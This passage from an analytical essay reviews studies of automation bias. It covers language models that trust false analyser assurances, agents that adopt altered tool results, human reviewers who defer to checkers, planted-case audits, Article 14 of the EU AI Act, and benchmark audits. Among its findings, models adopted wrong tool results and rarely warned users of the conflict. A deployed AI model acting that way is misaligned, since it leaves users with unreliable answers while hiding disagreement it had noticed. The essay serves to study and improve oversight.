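| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

Most rows are based on 83 vulnerable and 67 repaired functions, but the deepseek-v4-pro row is based on fewer than 30 of each. When given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flaws that it had found with true notes, and found one that it had missed with true notes. Four of the seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and significantly raised it in two.

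The 11-point drop in deepseek-chat's detection rate may overstate the effect of the false assurances. In the notes on a vulnerable function, the false assurance replaced a correct warning about the faulty code. The true notes, which included that warning, had raised the detection rate by about six points compared with no notes, although that gain could be chance. Perhaps half of the drop therefore came from losing the warning.

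Accuracy also hides deference in models that call nearly everything vulnerable, since a false alarm can't push them much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = share of "safe" verdicts with false assurances − share with true notes

alarm shift = share of "vulnerable" verdicts with false alarms − share with true notes

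asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift.

If false notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code in general, the asymmetry would be about zero. In the seven later models, it averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). The assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06, so false alarms moved verdicts away from what they claimed. Liu and Gao specified the asymmetry test before running those models, though no outside party recorded the date. One model, kimi-k2.6, called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes, and neither kind of false note shifted its verdicts.

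### Why an alarm starts a search

Liu and Gao's explanation is that an alarm prompts the model to look for the supposedly missing check at the flagged line, where it finds the check and clears the function. After an assurance, the model treats the work as done and moves on to other code. The models' written answers fit this explanation. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

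False assurances might instead be harder to refute, because showing that a check is absent means reading all the code where it could be. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately. The model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually refute an assurance when asked. Difficulty still seems to play some part, since in 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 functions and every false alarm in 48.

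The false alarms in this experiment were also unusually easy to refute, because the check was in the flagged function. In practice, an analyser may raise a false alarm because the check is in another function that it did not examine. A model that sees only the flagged function could search carefully and still uphold the alarm. False assurances from real tools may also be harder to refute than the invented ones, in which case the experiment underestimates their effect. The experiment covered only short C and C++ functions seen in isolation, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

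### Items the checker passes as clean

The result suggests that a model is a poor safeguard against a checker's misses if its prompt shows that the checker passed the item. For example, a platform that has a model re-examine a sample of unflagged posts might include "no match found" or "passed automated checks" in the prompt. If those words lead the model to stop looking, it will find fewer of the violations that the sample was meant to reveal. Liu and Gao tested specific assurances about lines of code, so a general pass mark might have a weaker effect, or a stronger one because it gives the model no particular claim to check.

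*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a related problem in models that write code and revise it using an analyser's warnings. Analysers miss many faults in program logic and authentication, and developers compensate with review and testing. When the analyser is the model's only guide, nothing catches those faults, and code with no warnings is often still insecure.

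Scepticism helps a model reject false alarms, but it can also make the model dismiss correct warnings. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify true warnings, it refuted 45% of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested language models on 200 real warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. When the models made the final decision, every one dismissed some of the confirmed bugs. GPT-5.5 dismissed between 11 and 18 of the 40.

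A model can miss flaws by dismissing an analyser's correct alarms or by trusting its false assurances, and which problem is worse depends on the analyser. Suppose that 100 functions have flaws, and the analyser flags 80 and gives false assurances about the other 20. If the model dismisses 30% of the correct alarms, it misses 24 flaws. If the false assurances lower its detection rate from 75% to 64%, it misses about two more. With an analyser that flags only 20 and passes 80, the model misses six flaws by dismissing alarms and about nine by trusting false assurances. These rates come from different models and code, so the totals are only illustrative. Liu and Gao call the analyser's guarantees the riskiest input, which seems right for an analyser that misses many flaws but not for one that catches nearly all of them.

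### False alarms that do mislead

A false alarm can do much more damage when the model has to fix what the tool flagged. In one test in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, the task required a program to accept network connections, but the analyser flagged the setting that allowed them as a risk. The models removed that setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first.

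Verdicts given without explanation can also mislead in either direction. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing messages for compliance, each labelled by people as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of those errors when it saw only the message, but 25 when it also saw the classifier's label. When the researchers replaced the classifier's correct labels with wrong ones, GPT-4.1 changed about 10% of its correct judgements to match.

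In a second experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues gave eight models 20 texts to score from 0 to 5, sometimes adding a random earlier score, always below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when shown this kind of false alarm, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 22 percentage points fewer texts. This result may differ from Liu and Gao's because their alarms identified an operation the model could inspect, whereas a bare score gives it nothing to check. Many moderation flags are closer to a bare score, so a platform shouldn't assume that its model reviewer will resist false positives.

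Showing a model similar past cases can also influence its verdict. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the outcomes and the facts of those cases pushed a model's decisions in opposite directions. An operator who retrieves past cases for a model reviewer therefore can't predict their effect from the outcomes alone.

### Adopting a wrong result over a correct answer

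A model may follow a wrong tool because it cannot answer the question on its own. To rule this out, Yang, Song and colleagues (*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 2026) first recorded which questions 14 models could answer correctly without a tool, then gave the models tools whose results they had altered in plausible ways.

| Source of the wrong result | Adopted overall | Adopted where the model was right without the tool |
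|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summary by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculation by a code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading altered search results. Newer models did better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still abandoned between 33% and 40% of their correct answers on a smaller set of search questions.

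Some models noticed the conflict but adopted the wrong result anyway. In the code-executor test, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in at least 88% of the runs where they adopted a wrong result, and they often wrote the correct value in their reasoning. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of answers that adopted a wrong result included a warning to the user. Six models adopted 40% of wrong calculations when they came from the code executor but about 2% when the user supplied the same figures, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

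Other studies give different rates. ClashEval, an earlier study that Liu and Gao cite, found that models replaced their own correct answers with wrong retrieved content more than 60% of the time. *ToolGate* (2026), which tested models that interpret images, found that a wrong tool result spoiled a correct answer in only 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a similar disagreement between two older studies. In one, researchers changed only the answer in a passage, and models ignored the contradicting passage about 47% of the time. In the other, models followed fluent, purpose-written passages about 96% of the time.

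A checker that gives well-written reasons for a wrong flag may therefore be more persuasive than one that gives only a score. Good citations do little to protect reviewers from being misled in this way. *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) used a model to explain a medical classifier's diagnoses. Another model rated the explanations as about equally well grounded in evidence whether the classifier was right or wrong (3.60 against 3.63 out of 5), though the classifier was wrong in only eight cases.

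Wrong findings do the most harm when they persist. In Zhang, Wan and colleagues' *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, checked facts with 84.2% accuracy when its searches returned good evidence, 67.1% when they returned none and 11.0% when they kept returning misleading passages. On a separate set of questions, the model recovered most of its performance when only the first search returned misleading passages. A wrong entry in a bank is similarly persistent, because a second query returns the same wrong match.

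### Getting the model to check

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The most promising instruction presented each assurance as a claim to verify. The most promising procedure added a separate call in which the model compared every claim with the code, quoted the line that settled it, and marked the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The audit prompt then listed the refuted claims under a heading that warned the model not to rely on them. The table shows the share of flaws found when the notes contained false assurances.

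| Remedy | Model and functions | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recast as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, original set | 64% | 82% |
| Recast as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, new set | 38% | 45% |
| Separate check | deepseek-chat, final test | 54% | 66% |
| Separate check | qwen-plus, final test | 78% | 84% |

The gain from the instruction shrank on new functions and was no longer significant (p = 0.30), probably because Liu and Gao had picked the best of four remedies on the same functions they used to measure its gain. They then developed the separate check on one set and tested it once on another. With the check, deepseek-chat gained 12 points (p = 0.002), with no loss when the notes were true. The six-point gain for qwen-plus could be chance (p = 0.13).

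The 12-point gain is larger than the loss from the false assurances. On the final test, deepseek-chat found only about six points fewer flaws with false assurances than with true notes. The separate check may therefore have done more than cancel the false assurances. Telling the model that a supposed safety check does not exist in effect gives it a correct warning about the faulty line. In an earlier comparison, removing the refuted claims without mentioning them gained only six points, about half as much as showing them.

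Instructions had limited effect in other settings too. Yang and colleagues told models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, which reduced how often they adopted wrong search results from 75.4% to 70.0% and wrong calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%. A warning to disregard earlier verdicts removed the average accuracy loss in Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance task but did not help in a scoring task. Zhang and colleagues found that rejecting bad evidence helps only if the model can judge well without it.

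A language model need not make the final decision on a claim that a program can test. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, the model reconstructed the surrounding code, and a program analysis determined whether the reported error could occur. This removed between 78 and 102 of the 160 false alarms, depending on the model, without dismissing any of the 40 confirmed bugs. Letting GPT-5.5 decide instead gave slightly higher overall accuracy because it removed more false alarms, but it also missed real bugs.

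Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend not showing the reviewing model the earlier verdict where the workflow allows it. Liu and Gao tried a compromise in which the model audited the code first, then read the notes and reconsidered. This raised detection by only about five points when the notes gave false assurances, so a model can still abandon its own conclusion after reading the tool's.

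## Arranging the review so that it catches the checker's errors

If seeing the checker's verdict sways people, hiding it until they have decided can help. Liu and Gao tried this on models and gained only about five points. It works somewhat better on people, but it has drawbacks, and in many review queues it is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

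Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or first give their own answer, which they could then revise.

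When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. With a forcing step, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People with no AI were right 49% of the time, so the forcing steps recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three steps did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a simple pause.

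Over all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with a forcing step (57%) as without one (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. If the same gain and loss applied elsewhere, a forcing step would improve overall accuracy only where the checker is wrong on more than about a fifth of items. That includes the moderation queue in the first section, where nine flags in ten are wrong, but not a live face-recognition system whose alerts are nearly always right. (The five-point loss is an inference from rounded averages and could be chance.)

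In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's verdicts from the start, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing them. The table covers findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the right answer is most certain.

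| Radiologist's error | AI shown from the start | Radiologist decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld the AI's false flag | 41% | 36% |
| Missed a finding the AI had also missed | 27% | 25% |
| Rejected the AI's correct flag | 11% | 8% |
| Reported a finding the AI had correctly left unflagged | 4% | 6% |

The wrongful uphold rate (first row) was five points lower when the radiologists decided first, but with so few radiologists the difference could be chance. Deciding first added negligible time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

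The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and kept their own view in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. This protects against a bad checker's errors but also loses the benefit of an accurate checker, and the AI in this experiment was more accurate than either group. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a similar tendency in psychologists, who were more willing to accept an AI's triage advice when it matched their own judgement.

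Some newer results are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. A warning at the right moment cut the share of steered choices they accepted from 71.7% to 53.7%. Requiring a written reply to the warning had no detectable added benefit, though 30 people per group may have been too few to detect a small one. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing steps failed to correct for biased AI advice about mental health emergencies.

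Having the reviewer decide before she sees the checker's result also does little good if the queue contains only flagged items. She already knows the checker flagged each one, so hiding the score and the word "match" hides very little. The operator has to mix in items that the checker passed. One passed item for every three flagged ones would add about 3,650 items to the first section's queue of 10,940, or roughly 122 hours of work at two minutes each. A face-search operator could mix in pairs of lookalikes known to be different people.

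### Showing a score without a verdict

A checker's flag can influence a reviewer more than the score behind it. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists could see the AI's confidence in each finding, and a red triangle marked findings scored 60% or higher. Those who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings that the AI scored from 55% to 59%, but 48% of those it scored from 60% to 65%.

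The triangle explains only part of that jump. Radiologists who decided first reported 25% of the lower group and 40% of the higher one. They hardly ever revised, so most of their 15-point jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. That leaves about 13 of the 28 points for the triangle to explain.

An operator could remove the mark and show only the score, preferably explained in words, such as "23 of 25 digits agree" for a hash. But a score alone may not make a reviewer more sceptical. One version of Buçinca and colleagues' system showed participants the AI's confidence whenever it was low, which made no significant difference.

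The wording of a checker's output may also affect how readily reviewers defer to it. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions showed no racial bias without advice, but instructions from a biased algorithm swayed both groups. A label such as "resembles entry 4,512" is not an instruction, and an operator could test whether reviewers defer to it less than to "remove".

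### When an explanation helps

Explanations often make people trust a checker more, whether or not it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used three datasets on which an AI was about as accurate as people. Adding explanations did not improve the combined results of the people and the AI, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, right or wrong.

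*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests why. In several of the earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a passage could read either the passage or the AI's paragraph about it. Many people read neither carefully and accepted the AI's answer.

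Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test whether explanations keep people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. A simulated AI suggested the exit to each maze. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people followed a wrong suggestion. On harder ones, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, people with explanations followed fewer wrong suggestions. Explanations that were easier to understand helped more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

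A simple version of their argument is that a reviewer checks a flag when

*q* × *B* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance, in her view, that the flag is wrong, *B* is what catching an error is worth to her, and *c* is the effort of checking. If she thinks one flag in 200 is wrong, catching an error has to be worth more than 200 checks. Reviewers of a very accurate checker will therefore check only if it is almost effortless.

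By this test, a long rationale from a language-model judge is a poor explanation, because the reviewer has to read both the rationale and the item. A quotation of the offending sentence with the rule number is better. For a bank, the best explanation is probably the banked image, shown next to the post with the rule it broke and the labeller's reason. The reviewer can then see in a few seconds that the image is a joke about the police. None of these experiments tested this display, so its benefit is inferred from the maze experiments, and a route through a maze is easier to verify than a judgement about satire.

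The screen should also include a separate question about the exemplar, "Does the banked image break this rule?", before the question of whether the images match. This adds only a few seconds. The display also exposes reviewers to more disturbing images, and it works only where the platform has kept the originals.

An operator can also combine explanations with a prompt for the reviewer to reflect. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The Google DeepMind result in the section on human reviewers fits the same pattern, because the raters saw evidence they could check without an AI verdict they could simply accept.

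### How much time each case gets

Heavy workloads and tight time limits make automation bias more likely in medicine, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. *MDEF-AI* cites an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which poor recommendations influenced clinicians more when they were under mental strain. But the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment did not abandon correct judgements more often under time pressure. More time probably helps when the reviewer has something useful to do with it, such as reading the thread or ringing a witness.

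Spending the same two minutes on every flag is a poor use of reviewers' time. If 2,000 flags come from one banked image, reviewing them separately takes about 67 hours, and each reviewer has only two minutes to consider whether the image belongs in the bank. If the operator groups flags by the exemplar they matched, someone could spend 20 minutes on the image before anyone looks at the posts. If the image is harmless, all 2,000 flags can be dismissed together. Grouping can't resolve cases such as a propaganda still, where the decision depends on each post, but it would have worked for the Colombian police cartoon.

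### A second reviewer who does not see the flag

Agreement between two reviewers provides less assurance if both have seen the checker's verdict. Fogliato and colleagues found that agreement among radiologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.55 for those who saw the AI's output from the start and 0.49 for those who decided before seeing it. Their accuracy was nearly the same (91% and 90%), so a manager who judged the review by its consistency would have had little reason to prefer the first group.

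The value of a second reviewer depends on what she sees. Suppose a checker produces 100 false positives, of which 20 come from harmless banked images and 80 from loose matches. A reviewer whose screen shows only "match" upholds 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. A blind reviewer, who sees the post and the rule but neither the flag nor the first decision, upholds 10% of both. If a flag stands only when everyone upholds it, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent within each kind, the results are:

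| Arrangement | From bad exemplars | From loose matches | Total upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who sees the flag | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Two reviewers who both see it | 16.2 | 0.8 | 17 |
| One who sees it and one who is blind | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

In this invented example, a second reviewer who sees the flag prevents most of the errors from loose matches but very few of those from bad exemplars. A blind reviewer prevents both kinds, but would do worse if they shared the first reviewer's misunderstandings.

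Requiring two reviewers to agree also loses correct flags. If each independently rejects 10% of the correct flags, 19% are lost, so sending disagreements to a third person is better than dropping the flag. To save time, the operator could send only upheld flags for a second review. In the first section's example with a wrongful uphold rate of 10%, the second review would cover 1,949 flags and take about 65 hours, compared with 365 hours for every flag. The operator would also have to include some rejected and unflagged items, or the second reviewer would know that a colleague had upheld everything she sees.

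### Finding what the checker missed

Reviewers can find the checker's misses only if they see unflagged items, and sampling those items at random is a slow way to find misses. In the first section's example, 50 of the 989,060 unflagged items broke the rule. A reviewer who looked at 1,000 unflagged items at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one of those 50.

Sampling items that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. If 30 of the 50 misses are among the 10,000 items closest to it, a random 1,000 of those items would contain three misses on average and take about 33 hours to review. User reports are a better source of violations that resemble nothing in the bank.

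Even when one of the checker's misses is in the queue, the reviewer may overlook it because misses are so rare. In the visual-search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people overlooked 30% of targets when 1 picture in 100 contained a target. If reviewers overlooked the same share here, they would find about two of the three misses, and the operator would estimate 21 misses near the threshold instead of 30. Adding 100 known violations to the 1,000 items would raise the share of violations to about 9%, close to the level at which Wolfe's participants overlooked 16%. If reviewers catch 84 of the 100, the operator can correct for what they overlook by dividing the number of new misses they find by 0.84, assuming the known violations are about as hard to spot.

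### Measuring the wrongful uphold rate

The same method measures how often reviewers confirm false positives. The operator puts items with known answers into the queue, where they look like any other flag, and counts the mistakes. If reviewers uphold 30 of 100 planted false positives, the wrongful uphold rate is 30%. The 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*u*(1 − *u*) / *n*),

where *u* is the measured rate and *n* the number of planted cases. Here it is about nine points, so the true rate probably lies between 21% and 39%. With 400 cases the margin would be about 4.5 points. It is wider than the formula suggests if the cases are copies of a few images or if only a few people reviewed them.

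The average can hide which kinds of false positive reviewers tend to uphold. Suppose 50 of the plants are loose matches, of which reviewers uphold three (6%), and 50 are exact copies of harmless banked images, of which they uphold 27 (54%). The average is 30%, but if nine in ten of the false positives in the real queue are loose matches, reviewers wrongly uphold about 11% of all the false positives there. The test is less reliable for judging individual reviewers. If 20 reviewers each see five plants and all have a true rate of 30%, about three of them will uphold three or more by chance.

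An operator also has to plant correct flags, because a reviewer who rejects every flag would have a wrongful uphold rate of zero. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about sales listings, counts both "detrimental adherence", which means following the AI when it is wrong, and "detrimental override", which means overruling it when it is right.

The operator can find out whether the checker's verdict caused the mistakes by hiding it on a random half of the planted cases. Decide-first review provides similar information without a separate group. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard laboratory version, in which people answer, see advice and answer again, and researchers compare the two answers. If a reviewer rejects a planted false positive and then upholds it after seeing the score, she has followed the checker, but if she upholds it both times,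 the mistake was her own.

These results call for different changes.

| Result with planted cases | Change to try first |
|---|---|
| Many false positives upheld when the verdict is visible, few when it is hidden | Decide-first review, and no "flagged" mark |
| Many upheld either way | More context, training, or a reviewer who knows the language |
| Many upheld only where the banked image is harmless | Show the exemplar and its record, and ask about it separately |
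| Many correct flags rejected | Easier checking, or a higher threshold if nearly all flags are wrong |
| Known violations overlooked among unflagged items | More time, or a larger share of known violations |

The measured rate also shows whether the threshold is still justified. In the threshold section's example, a 10% cut-off made sense because reviewers upheld only 2% of false positives. If they uphold 30%, the cut-off should be about 60%, with the example's other figures unchanged. Even at 21%, the low end of the margin of error, it should be about 51%. The operator should raise the threshold and keep it higher until the review improves.

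Planted cases take longer to prepare than to review. Reviewing 100 takes just over three hours, but establishing the correct answers takes 50 hours if three people each spend ten minutes on every case. Those three should work without seeing the checker's score. The cases should come from real past errors, since invented ones may be too easy. The operator must also make sure that a planted flag never leads to the removal of someone's post or a police inquiry, and never enters the exemplar set.

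### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article uses.

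When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Uses for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate, so many police face searches could be exempt. "Separately" suggests that each person checks independently, but the article does not explicitly forbid showing the second person the first person's decision.

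These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include biometrics and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to those meant for public authorities. Annex III does not list content moderation, so most matching banks will fall outside these rules. British police are not subject to them either.

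Awareness of a bias may do little to prevent it. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people briefed beforehand about manipulative tactics were the best at spotting them but accepted about as many of the chatbot's suggestions as people with no help. The intervention that did reduce acceptance did not increase the awareness people reported. Manipulation by a chatbot differs from a wrong flag, but the result is a reason to test reviewers' decisions as well as their training. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test.

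### Whether a duty of oversight can make things worse

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring such oversight has two flaws. The first is that most of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors. The second follows from the first, because officials who assume that oversight works feel safe adopting flawed tools, and the vendors and policymakers responsible for those tools face less accountability for the harm. The police face search illustrates his concern. The Home Office defends it by pointing to human checks, but police forces have not measured how often those checks fail.

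Reviewers' tendency to accept a checker's errors may depend on how the review is arranged. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when checking it was easier or better paid, and they reject the idea that over-reliance is inevitable. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, which used findings with a fairly certain answer, radiologists rejected about 60% of the AI's false flags and caught about three quarters of its misses. Such review is too unreliable to excuse a bad tool, but it is far better than none.

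Article 14 also partly addresses the second flaw. It presents oversight as a protection against risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, not as a replacement for them. It is unclear whether officials will treat it that way. The provider designs the oversight, but the organisation using the system largely controls workloads and targets, so each can blame the other when reviewers let errors through.

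Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as intended, before the public or its representatives approve its use. The agency could get some of that evidence from a trial that includes planted cases and has the reviewers, screens and time limits it plans to use.

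## Auditing an exemplar set before deployment

The exemplar set needs its own test before the checker handles real items, separate from the planted cases that test the reviewers. A judge's prompt is quick to audit because three people can relabel its six examples in an hour, and the developer can then compare several sets of examples. A bank may hold 100,000 entries, so the auditor has to decide which to check and how much to conclude from a clean result.

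### Fixing the rule, the list and the records

The auditor first writes down the rule that every entry should satisfy, and freezes a copy of the set so that it doesn't change during the audit. Without a written rule, annotators can't say whether a label is wrong. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, faced this problem with a collection of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to test document classifiers. The collection has 16 categories, such as "letter" and "invoice", but its creators never published definitions of them.

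Larson and Leach wrote definitions themselves and could have made some of the choices differently. Scanned cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". They assigned cheques to "budget", where these were more common, so every cheque labelled "invoice" counted as an error. Seven student volunteers then checked all 400,000 documents over about two years. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, but a different rule about cheques would have given a different figure.

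The auditor then checks the provenance data. A program can do most of this by listing entries that lack a labeller, rule version or original image, and entries whose labeller had seen the checker's score before labelling them. If nobody can establish why an entry is in the bank, the operator should at least send its matches to a reviewer instead of acting on them automatically.

### What a random sample can prove

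The next step is to draw entries at random and have several people relabel them without seeing the existing labels. If a share *e* of the bank is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* entries contains no wrong ones is (1 − *e*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 300 entries, *e* is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the bank is wrong, which still allows 1,000 wrong entries in a bank of 100,000. If the sample does contain errors, the limit rises:

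| Wrong entries in a sample of 300 | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong entries this allows in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 3,500 |

Deleting the one wrong entry found does not bring the limit back to 1%, because the other 99,700 entries are unchanged. The auditor should also set the sample size in advance, or she may be tempted to keep drawing entries until the result looks good.

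Three annotators who each spend two minutes on every entry need a combined 30 hours for 300 entries. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean entries and 300 hours. The size of the bank hardly affects these numbers unless the sample is a large part of the bank.

The calculation assumes that annotators recognise every wrong entry they see. The auditor can check this by planting known errors, as in a review queue. If the annotators catch 80% of them, a clean sample of 300 gives a limit of 1% / 0.8 = 1.25%. She should also mix in harmless images from outside the bank, so that the annotators can't guess the existing label. Larson and Leach's volunteers saw the assigned category and decided whether each document fitted it, which may have made them more lenient.

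Samples may also understate the error rate because reviewers see less of each category. Larson and colleagues had checked 16,000 of the same documents in an earlier study. The full review found an error rate 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points higher than that sample had suggested, depending on how they counted documents that fit two categories. Chance would explain only about 0.4 points. Larson and Leach suggest that people who go through a whole category see more borderline cases, and that some patterns are visible only across many documents. For example, press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation".

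### Busy entries and small groups

A random sample gives every entry the same weight, although a few entries may cause most of the wrong flags. In the earlier example, ten of the bank's 10,000 entries were wrong, and one of the ten, a popular cartoon, matched 2,000 posts a day. A random sample of 300 entries would miss all ten about 74% of the time and include the cartoon only 3% of the time. The auditor could truthfully report that less than 1% of the entries were wrong, even though 17% of the flags were wrong.

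To find such entries before release, the operator can run the bank on real uploads for a week or two, recording matches without acting on them. Annotators then check every entry that matched often. The cartoon would top that list on the first day. If the auditor instead drew 300 matches at random, about 50 would be copies of the cartoon.

Each group also needs its own sample. In Larson and Leach's review, 1.5% of the labels were wrong for résumés and 31.3% for letters, so the overall rate of 10.5% described neither well. Suppose a bank has 95,000 captions in English and 5,000 in a second language. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 in the second language. If a tenth of that language's entries were wrong, all 15 would still be correct about one time in five. Finding no errors in those 15 shows only that the language's error rate is below 18%. To show that it is below 1% in each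 language, a reviewer would need 300 entries from each, all without errors.

With many groups, some will pass by luck. If ten languages each had an error rate of just over 1%, each would have about a 5% chance of a clean sample, and the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. Raising the sample to about 530 entries per language lowers that 40% chance to 5%.

Relabelling finds wrong entries but not missing ones. To measure coverage, the auditor can collect violations that users reported, rather than ones the checker found, and calculate the share that the bank matches for each language and each movement. She should also count the entries that come from contexts such as news or satire, where the same image may be allowed.

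### Audits that look where errors are likely

A targeted audit finds more faults per hour than a random one, but its result applies only to the items it covered. One example is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI models fix problems in real software. An automated grader runs reference tests on each model's code and accepts the code if it passes them all. If a reference test is faulty, the grader wrongly rejects every correct solution that fails it.

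According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests or descriptions. Many of the tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a specific function name.

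The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of all 500. The audit is weak evidence about the other 362. Tests that reject correct code are probably rarer there because o3 usually passed, but for the same reason, tests that accept bad code could be more common. If OpenAI had also reviewed a random 100 of the 362 and found no faults, it could have said with 95% confidence that at most nine of the 362 were flawed. Adding the 82 already found would give at most 91 flawed problems, or about 18% of the whole set.

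Three experts had independently vetted each of the 500 problems in 2024. Their review removed many bad problems from an original pool of 1,699 but missed these 82, which later models' failures helped locate. An auditor can use failed appeals or surprising matches in the same way to decide which exemplars in a bank to check.

OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, the test it had recommended as a replacement, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers judged each of the 286 before seeing the software's analysis and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the whole set. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200, or 27.4%. Neither review examined the other 445 tasks, which both percentages count as sound. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by someone who audited the whole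 set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This lower estimate doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, which also include tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass.

### Searching for near-duplicates

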